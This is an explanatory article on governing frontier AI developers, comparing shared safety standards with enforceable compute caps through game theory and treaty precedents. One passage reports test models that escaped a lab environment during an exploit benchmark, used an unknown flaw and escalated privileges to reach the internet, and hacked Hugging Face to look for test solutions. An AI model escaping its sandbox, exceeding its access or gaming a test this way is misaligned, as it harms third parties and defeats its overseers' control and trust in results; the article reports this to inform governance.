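# Self-enforcing safety standards and enforceable compute limits for frontier AI developers

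## What are the two approaches, and why are they compared?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Researchers, politicians and many of the companies' employees want these firms to accept some restraint, and the proposals fall roughly into two groups. One group would have developers share a safety standard, such as a common way to test models or report failures. The other would limit compute, meaning the processing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips available to do it.

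The two approaches give companies different incentives to comply. A developer that tests its models the way its rivals test theirs gives up little and may gain something. A developer that limits its compute gives up progress, and on the usual account it does best when its rivals obey the limit and it does not. A shared safety standard might therefore last without enforcement, whereas a compute limit would need monitoring and penalties. The two are compared because the rule that companies find easiest to keep may not be the one that improves safety most.

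### Compute, evaluations and incident reports

Analysts can measure a company's compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Chips differ in processing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches how a hypothetical developer might divide its total compute, with 64% going to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and small shares to misuse monitoring, other research and idle chips.

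The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second in the number formats common in training. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of that rate for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times as much. That figure is a compute threshold, which a developer may cross but takes on extra duties by doing so, whereas a compute cap is a limit the developer may not cross.

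An evaluation tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether AI agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities. Two companies' results on the same test may not be comparable if one company allows its model more attempts or switches off the model's refusals. An evaluation protocol is a written procedure that specifies these conditions.

ExploitGym also figures in the best-known incident report of 2026. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym at the time.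 They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, gained enough privileges to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI chose what to disclose and how to describe it. An incident reporting format would settle that beforehand, with agreed fields for details such as the model involved, the safeguards in force and the time that passed before anyone noticed.

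### What a rule regulates, and what makes it hold

Debates about AI rules often merge the question of what a rule regulates with the question of why developers follow it. A rule can regulate information and procedure, or it can regulate the quantity of compute. Developers may follow it out of self-interest or because an outside enforcer makes them. All four combinations are possible, though people tend to picture standards as voluntary and compute limits as compulsory.

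| | Own interest makes it hold | An outside enforcer makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Information and procedure** | Developers use one evaluation protocol because each wants comparable results | A law requires developers to publish their safety procedures |
| **Quantity of compute** | A developer sets a cap on its own compute | A government sets compute shares and auditors check them |

A developer that wants to show customers its model is safer than a rival's has a reason to use the rival's test, since a good score on a private test proves little. Reputation can also give developers a reason to adopt a rival's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested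 in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, and it covers only practices that recruits or customers care about.

The same kind of rule can also be written into law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger rules, under which the government could block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to secure their development environments and test their own defences. Both rely on a regulator for enforcement, but neither limits how much compute a developer can use.

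A developer would have a voluntary compute cap if it faced no penalty for exceeding the cap and chose on its own to adopt one, such as the 15% ceiling on compute for capabilities research that Larsen and Dean suggest in the blog version of their proposal. No frontier developer appears to have done this by December 2026. The nearest case is Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and says the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. However, Anthropic did not promise to use fewer chips once the run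 began.

Anthropic had earlier made a more open-ended pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge, partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two episodes suggest that a developer will sometimes accept a short delay whose length it controls. They give much less reason to think it would keep to a limit that bound it for as long as its rivals kept going.

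The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy plans, tentatively proposes a compulsory version in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The US government would require each company to spend a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 70%, on running models for outside customers, and another minimum share, perhaps 25%, on safety work. Together, those minimums would cap everything else at 5%. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. They would not have to judge whether each project was really safety work, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, and few would give away a valuable advance to their rivals.

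Some proposals fall between the two approaches. Dean and Larsen also want each company to publish a regular, audited account of how it divides its compute, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure. This would require companies to report their compute use but wouldn't limit it, so a company could report that it spent 90% on capabilities research without breaking any rule. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named neither a starting level nor a date. His limits would apply to capability rather than compute directly, but a company would be tempted to exceed them for much the same reason as a compute limit, because complying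 would hold back its models.

### Binding, enforceable and self-enforcing

A rule is binding if the law requires a company to follow it, whether or not anyone can detect or punish a breach. It is enforceable if some body can detect a breach and impose a penalty greater than the gain. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth $500 million to a developer and that inspectors would catch one breach in five. If the developer weighed only money, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it. A law with a smaller fine would still be binding but would not deter that developer.

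The disclosures Dean and Larsen propose face this gap. Companies would first put the figures in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with "real liability", such as financial disclosures or a regulation with enough force to deter misreporting. The figures would stay the same, but a false one would have more serious consequences for the company in the second channel. A rule can also be enforceable without being legally binding, if an industry body can catch offenders and exclude them from something valuable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between the US president and six technology companies, creates no legal obligation, so any force it has must come from something other than a legal duty to comply.

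A standard can be "self-enforcing" in a narrow or a broad sense. In the narrow sense, each party benefits from complying even if the parties will never deal with each other again. One example is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. If every other developer reports results under one evaluation protocol, and customers have learned to read those results, a developer that invents its own protocol mostly harms itself.

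In the broad sense, a party gives something up by complying today, but does so because the other parties would retaliate if it didn't. Suppose two developers have each agreed to spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research. Either could gain by quietly raising its share to 60%. But if its rival would see the change in the next disclosure and do the same, the cheater would gain only a short lead and permanently lose its rival's restraint. This arrangement needs no regulator, but it works only if each side detects a breach soon enough to respond effectively and the short lead isn't decisive. A rule that is self-enforcing only in the broad sense can therefore fail when information is poor, even though every party would prefer to keep it.

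### Why the choice became practical in 2026

By mid-2026 the US government was already intervening in model releases. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

In late July, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for a pause. A copy of the launch-day list by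 the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; the total later passed 1,200. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing. The signatories disagreed about whether and how to slow down. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing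 the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

The letter did not specify what the tools should regulate or who should enforce them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Gold lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed the idea. A week after the letter, Lifland and colleagues proposed compulsory compute shares. Policymakers now had two proposals that addressed the same worry, a standards body and a compute limit, and people inside the companies that would have to comply supported restraint.

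### A test for any rule

A rule is self-enforcing in the narrow sense if a developer would still comply when its rivals complied and it expected no penalty, including fines and retaliation by rivals. Otherwise, the rule needs either a credible threat of retaliation or an outside enforcer. The test assumes that rivals comply because abandoning a protocol nobody else uses, or a cap everyone else has broken, doesn't show whether a company would cheat on a working agreement.

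A common evaluation protocol is plausibly self-enforcing, at least while customers and regulators want comparable results. It is less clear whether incident reporting is self-enforcing, because a developer may want to read its rivals' reports but keep its own failures quiet, even if it has no objection to the reporting form.

Compute caps look like the clearest failure, and several insiders describe them that way. In a comment on the letter, published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that by default each company and country has an interest in accelerating as hard as it can, even if humanity does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position with a term from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking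 an agreement whatever the others do, though all are better off if all keep it.

Much of the testimony is weaker than that label suggests, however. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in his comment on the letter that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and an Anthropic executive objects to promises made while competitors race ahead. Both describe what a company does when its rivals do not hold back, but the test is what it would do if they did. A developer that races only because it fears falling behind might gladly slow down once it was sure the others would too, and would need reassurance more than punishment, but a developer that wants to win would treat its rivals' restraint as a chance to get ahead.

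## When does an agreement enforce itself?

Two games with made-up numbers show why a reporting format and a compute cap give developers different reasons to comply. In the first game, two developers each choose a format for publishing their test results. Format A is the better design, but either format works if both developers use it. If they choose differently, customers can't compare the results and neither developer gains anything. The first number in each cell is developer 1's payoff and the second is developer 2's.

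| | Developer 2 uses A | Developer 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When both developers use A, one that switches to B falls from 3 to 0, so nobody needs to watch or threaten it. But B is also stable, because if both use B, the first to switch to A falls from 2 to 0. They may therefore stay with the inferior format for years. A developer that doesn't know what its rival will do should choose A if it puts the chance of the rival choosing A above 40%, since at 40% the two formats have the same expected payoff (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

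In the second game, the developers have agreed on a compute cap and each decides whether to keep it.

| | Developer 2 keeps the cap | Developer 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer 1 does better by breaking the cap whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Developer 2 is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both break the cap and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

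In the 1980s the political scientists Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal used this contrast to explain why some international agreements need policing and others don't. In Stein's terms, the format game calls for coordination and the cap game for collaboration. To coordinate, governments mostly have to agree on one rule and make it known, while to collaborate they also have to define cheating and find a way to detect it. Parties that need to coordinate can still disagree about which rule to choose. If A were developer 1's own format and B were developer 2's, their payoffs might be 3 and 2 under A but 2 and 3 under B. Each company would push for its own format, though neither would want to use a different format from the other.

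Real agreements are often harder to classify. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that the distinction is clear in a two-player table but difficult to apply to many players with mixed motives. One treaty can also contain both problems. The environmental economist Scott Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that countries may want to join a treaty only if enough others join, which is coordination, while the treaty asks them for something each would rather leave to the others.

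### Retaliation

The cap game describes a single choice, but developers would face that choice every quarter. Suppose each developer keeps the cap until it sees the other break it, then ignores the cap for good. Whether this threat deters them from breaking the cap depends on how much they care about the future. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The discount factor is lower for a developer that is impatient or thinks the competition may be over by then.

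A developer that keeps the cap forever gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). If its rival takes k periods to notice a breach, a developer that breaks the cap gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that. The total is (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Keeping the cap is at least as good when 3 is no less than 5 − 4dᵏ, in other words when

dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

d has to be at least 0.5 if the rival notices a breach after one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. A company that is perfectly patient but sees a 20% chance each quarter that some event will end the competition has a d of 0.8. Retaliation would deter it from a breach that its rival would spot within three quarters, since 0.8³ is about 0.51, but not from one that could stay hidden for a year, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, which is below the required 0.5.

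A larger payoff from breaking the agreement makes the condition stricter. If a lone breaker got 20 per period instead of 5, dᵏ would have to be at least 0.89, and a breach that took four periods to detect would require a d of about 0.97.

The developers also may not carry out the threat. After a breach, both get 1 per period when they could be getting 3, so they have good reason to forgive each other and start again. A developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear from breaching the agreement. Barrett makes this objection to the folk theorems, a family of game theory results under which sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome. He points out that the usual versions assume nobody renegotiates, whereas governments renegotiate all the time.

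Two players can avoid this problem with a penance. For one period after a breach, the offender keeps to the cap while the injured developer exceeds it. The injured developer gets 5, so it has no reason to waive the penance. If the rival sees the breach after one period, the offender gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 a period later, so the penance deters cheating if d is at least two thirds. The offender would accept the penance because refusing would only delay the return to normal.

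Barrett finds that with three or more players, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. Players who punish an offender usually hurt themselves too, and a larger breach requires a punishment that hurts them more. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others. The small number of frontier developers is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that they could enforce a cap by retaliating against violators.

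### Fines

An outside enforcer can enforce the cap without relying on anyone's patience, as long as the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from a breach. A lone breaker in this game gains 2, so if the enforcer catches a breach with probability p and imposes a fine F, pF has to be at least 2. An enforcer that catches a quarter of breaches needs a fine of at least 8, which is more than the 5 the breaker earned. If the company couldn't pay 8, raising the fine beyond what it could pay would make no difference, and the enforcer would have to catch a larger share of breaches.

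A fine that is somewhat too small can deter only one of the two developers. Suppose pF is 1.5. If its rival keeps the cap, a developer does better by breaking it, which brings 3.5 rather than 3. If its rival has broken the cap, the developer does better by keeping it, which brings 0 rather than −0.5. In the stable outcome, one developer races ahead and pays its fines while the other complies, so a weak penalty could give the lead to whichever company breaks the cap first.

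Barrett notes that a third party who can enforce an agreement solves the prisoner's dilemma even if the players meet only once. Countries don't have such a third party, so treaty research focuses on agreements that enforce themselves. Developers within one country do have a government that can fill this role. The treaty research is most relevant to bargains that companies make among themselves and to those between countries such as the United States and China.

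### Changing the payoffs

A third method leaves the developers free to break the cap but makes doing so less attractive. Suppose a group of customers will buy only from developers that belong to the agreement and keep the cap, and losing their business lowers the payoff of a developer that breaks the cap alone from 5 to 2. If both developers break the cap, the agreement has collapsed and the customers have nobody to favour, so the payoffs stay at 1 each.

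| | Developer 2 keeps the cap | Developer 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer 1 breaks it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or leave to catch a hare each. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Neither developer gains by breaking the cap while the other keeps it, or by going back to it alone once both have broken it. With these numbers, a developer should keep the cap if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will.

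A developer that races only because it fears falling behind is already in a stag hunt, and it might keep to the cap without any boycott if it regularly sees evidence that its rival is complying. If a developer would rather win the race than have both sides comply, its payoffs have to change before that evidence could be enough.

With many players, the stag hunt produces a tipping point. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a version by Barrett in which countries decide whether to cut pollution, and members of the treaty refuse to trade with non-members. Say there are N countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. Each trading partner that a country loses costs it g. If z other countries have joined, then

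joining is worth b(z + 1) − 1 − g(N − z − 1),

staying out is worth bz − gz.

With ten countries, b at 0.3 and g at 0.2, a country does better by joining once at least seven of the other nine have joined. If only six have, it does better outside, because joining would cut off its trade with the other three, and the trade it kept with the six wouldn't make up for both that loss and the cost of cutting pollution. This makes seven members the tipping point, below which the treaty unravels and above which every country wants to be in. If g were only 0.05, there would be no tipping point, because a country would do better outside even if all nine others had joined.

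Trade restrictions don't guarantee cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to the supply of a shared good produces a coordination game "at best". For cooperation to hold, members have to want to exclude non-members from trade, the exclusion has to hurt those left out, and enough members have to join at the start.

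### Broad and shallow, or deep and narrow

The theory is pessimistic about treaties without trade restrictions or some other link. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) assumes that no third party can enforce a treaty. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted that a treaty will have either many signatories who promise very little or a few who promise a lot.

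A simple model in the Bochum slides shows why. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whether to cut pollution, and each outsider chooses for itself. Take ten countries again, with a cost of 1 for each country that cuts and no trade restrictions. If b is 0.4, two members wouldn't cut, because each would get 0.8 at a cost of 1. Three members would cut, because each would get 1.2, a gain of 0.2 after costs. None of the three can gain by leaving, because the other two would then stop cutting. But a fourth country gets 1.2 by staying out and only 0.6, after costs, by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members and produces a total gain of 9, compared with 30 if all ten countries cut.

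If b is instead 0.15, the problem is less serious. It takes seven members to make cutting worthwhile, and seven join. They produce 3.5 out of a possible 5. The treaty has more than twice as many members and achieves a larger share of what is possible, but much less was possible. Barrett concludes more generally that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders would take penalties that nobody would want to impose.

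Negotiators can respond to free riding by asking for less. Barrett describes treaties that every country joins and obeys, but whose terms are so modest that they leave most of the problem in place. Countries still free ride under such a treaty, because its terms require little of them. A modest treaty can still be the better choice. In his survey *On International Cooperation* (2024), the economist Bård Harstad reports that standard models often predict no more than three members for an ambitious treaty, and explains that "modesty may pay" because a less demanding agreement attracts more participants.

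Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars conclude from this that penalties are unnecessary. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* sets out the opposing view, that high compliance without strong enforcement probably means the agreement was shallow. The same doubt would apply to an AI standard that every developer followed from the first day. To show that the standard had achieved something, one would need to find developers doing things they wouldn't have done without it.

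Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether it is harder to get countries to join or to get them to comply. Barrett argues that the worst thing a member can do is behave like a non-member, so penalties that are enough to stop countries from staying out will also stop members from cheating, "free-of-charge". Harstad replies that staying out is visible from the beginning, whereas a member that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Harstad's point seems more important for compute. A developer that openly refused a cap would face unrestrained rivals at once, but one that signed and cheated could have k periods at 5 before anyone reacted.

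### Oil tankers

International regulation of oil pollution is an unusually good test because it has applied two types of rule to the same ships at the same time. Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the captain discharged the mixture before reaching port. According to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995), an average tanker discharged about 400 tons of oil this way on each voyage, and all tankers together discharged a million tons or more a year.

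Under the MARPOL convention, tanker captains within 50 miles of a coast may release only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, they may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. For Mitchell's average tanker, the voyage limit is under 7 tons instead of 400.

A state needed aircraft or ships in the right place to catch a breach of the coastal or per-mile limit. Only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a captain who exceeded 60 litres per mile. The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load oil with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped the residue. But that check depended on inspectors in oil-exporting countries, which had less reason to care than the countries whose beaches were polluted.

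MARPOL also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water out of the cargo tanks, and crude oil washing cleans the tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers from before 1980 need at least one of the two, those from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and newer ones need both. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. But handling the residue carefully could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil and shipping companies preferred the discharge limits.

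Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, the opposite of what these costs would predict. Both rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners strong economic reasons to violate them, so he attributes the difference to how the rules worked. The savings from careful handling may also have gone to oil companies rather than independent tanker owners. Oil companies liked the limit for the whole voyage because it forced those owners to conserve oil that they would otherwise have dumped.

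The condition for fines explains much of this result. To use hypothetical percentages, if patrols caught 2% of illegal discharges, the penalty would have to be 50 times the gain, but if port inspectors spotted missing equipment 95% of the time, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough. Inspectors could look for the equipment in any port and while the ship was under construction, and an insurer could ask about it before covering the ship. States could also detain an offending ship, which cost the owner money immediately. And the owner decided whether to install the equipment only once, at the shipyard, whereas a captain could choose to dump oil on every voyage. In a separate article, Mitchell (1994) describes the system as coercing compliance, mainly by preventing violations.

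The equipment standard in this case wasn't self-enforcing. Owners would have saved $5 million by ignoring it, and they complied because ports could check for the equipment and governments could detain ships that lacked it. The case supports rules whose breach is easy to see, whether they are equipment standards or limits on quantities.

The rules also needed a powerful sponsor. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, traces the stronger system to the United States replacing Britain as the leading advocate. Shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid a costlier American proposal for double hulls. Inspections can also fail when they rely on paperwork. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* describes how Baltic states asking for proof of insurance from the shadow fleet (tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions) have had to deal with forged certificates and fictional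 ship registers.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to a compute cap. It limited the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigeration. Every country benefited from the ozone layer whether or not it gave up CFCs, so each had a reason to leave the effort to others. Even so, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and the world completed its phase-out of CFCs by 2010.

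Barrett gives much of the credit to a ban on trade in these chemicals between members and non-members. Such a ban often lacks credibility because it also hurts the countries that impose it. Here, members worried about leakage, the shift of production and use to countries outside the treaty as members cut back. The ban prevented that, so members had their own reason to enforce it.

India at first refused to join the treaty and planned to expand its CFC industry. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as the market open to non-members shrank and the treaty's members promised money to help with the phase-out. The payments mattered as well as the trade ban. Barrett argues that they made the threat of trade restrictions fairer to poor countries, but they also created the new problem of getting rich countries to pay. When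 Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they might restrict its trade, and this worked.

Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to carry out their threat to restrict products made with the chemicals. Threats that work are rarely carried out, so the scarcity of punishments under the protocol doesn't mean that countries would have complied without the threat. The scarcity also makes it hard to tell how much the ban achieved. Mitchell cautions that some agreements do well because their problem was easy. He cites research that found the protocol easier to enforce than the treaty on trade in endangered species, because only a limited number of facilities made the chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle animals.

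Barrett (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, ranks the Montreal Protocol as the best climate agreement so far, because the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricts also warm the planet. He cites an estimate that it cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol had attempted. Kyoto's negotiators focused on national emission targets and gave little thought to enforcement. Barrett advises starting with what an agreement can enforce and setting the targets afterwards. For a compute cap, that would mean settling how to detect and deter a breach before negotiating the FLOP limit.

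### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Segregated ballast tanks prevented much pollution by themselves, because a ship whose ballast never touches oil has far less oily water to dump, even if its captain is careless. An evaluation protocol has no comparable effect, because a developer can follow it fully, find a dangerous capability and continue training. The developer can also change a model or its safeguards after the test with a software update, whereas a shipowner would need a shipyard to remove a ballast tank.

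The tanker rules could also succeed if most ships complied, because the harm was roughly proportional to the amount of oil in the water. But a single developer or model could cause some of the harms people fear from AI, so a rule with 95% compliance might leave most of the danger in place.

The Montreal comparison is difficult to apply to compute because a frontier developer has no substitute that would let it give up chips and keep its place in the market. Mitchell observes that states tend to ban a harmful activity when they have alternatives at a reasonable cost, and otherwise only restrain its growth. In Harstad's climate models, a country that has invested in renewable energy similarly gains less by breaking its promise on emissions. Better algorithms come closest to a substitute for compute. They would make a cap easier to bear but also weaken it, because a developer could reach the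 same capability with less compute.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They add that great powers haven't accepted inspections as invasive as those smaller countries undergo for nuclear technology, and that inspections are especially awkward for cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows about them.

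The reward for cheating also differs, because a country that secretly made CFCs could sell more of them, while a developer that secretly broke a compute cap might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. Exclusion from a market would be a weak threat if that lead were worth more than the market. Montreal's trade ban also had time to work. The ozone treaty survived the five years India took to sign, but five years of unrestrained training by a major developer could defeat the purpose of a cap.

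AI has one advantage over both cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that its supply chain has several chokepoints and that its production may tend towards a few large companies, so governments could cut a cheater off from supplies and would have fewer companies to watch. Governments can also impose rules on the developers within their borders, which no one could do to the countries that signed MARPOL or the Montreal Protocol. But a compute cap would have to control AI development, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think nationally enforced standards are less promising for development than for deployment, because competition in development pushes companies and countries to cut corners.

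## Is competition among AI developers a prisoner's dilemma?

A compute cap needs an outside enforcer if developers would break it even while their rivals kept it. Researchers who model the AI race disagree about whether developers would, largely because they assume different things about how dangerous it is to move fast and how much a developer gains by moving first.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of how research capability, hostility between teams and uncertainty affect the teams' precautions, and therefore the chance of disaster. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon call this model foundational but object that it leaves out why the teams invest in AI at all. Their own model, written for the research organisation RAND, is about countries,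 but its arithmetic works equally well for companies.

### The gain from accelerating alone

In the RAND model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because it makes misuse, loss of control or war more likely.

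Suppose both start at the normal pace. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x but pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone brings a gain of 24 before subtracting c. With c at 15, each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off at the normal pace. With c at 40, neither gains by accelerating alone, and the normal pace is stable if both expect it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it incurs c either way. The model assumes that a second reckless project adds nothing to the danger of the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two were more dangerous than one.

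They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Suppose that if one country accelerates, its rival does the same from the next round onwards, and that ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. The country then receives the gain of 24 only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain is 2.4, far below the loss of 15. The normal pace is therefore stable, although a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if the country could hide its acceleration for ten rounds, the expected gain would rise to 15.6, and the threat of the rival's response would no longer deter it.

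### How much danger developers see

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case that the race is a stag hunt. Two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. A side that builds it alone keeps control with probability 1 − q and takes W from the other side. With probability q it loses control, and both sides lose D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is less than 0, the value of holding back together, when

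q > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the tipping point is a 10% chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the tipping point is 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the tipping point, because a side suffers that harm only if its rival builds.

The post, by a philosophy teacher, points out that Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. It argues that, given these estimates, an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in game-theoretic terms and wouldn't strictly need enforcement. The hard part would be verification and assurance.

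The arithmetic is correct, but a chief executive's public estimate may not be the right value for q. The model gives both sides the same chance of losing control, but a developer may think its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 30%, and D is nine times W. Building alone is still worth 0.5W to this developer, so it would break an agreement its rival was keeping. If both developers were this confident in their own AI, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considered the other dangerous.

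The people in charge may also value winning more than the examples assume. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that, for an individual leader, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If W were as large as D, the tipping point would be 50%. The examples also pose a starker choice than developers usually face. They decide how much compute to give the next model. A somewhat larger training run may add little risk while bringing a commercial advantage within months.

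### What the winner gets

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the prisoner's dilemma by questioning how much the winner would gain. They begin with a table that represents the usual case for racing. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The case assumes that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.

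They doubt that the winner would get this advantage. Rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres where it was running, and a country that raced might lose control of its own AI. Their revised table gives 3 for racing alone and 1 each if both race. A side that is certain its rival will hold back now gets 3 whether it races or not, so racing is no longer the better choice in every case. A slightly larger prize for racing alone would restore the prisoner's dilemma, and a slightly smaller one would produce a stag hunt. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so we can't tell from them which game it is.

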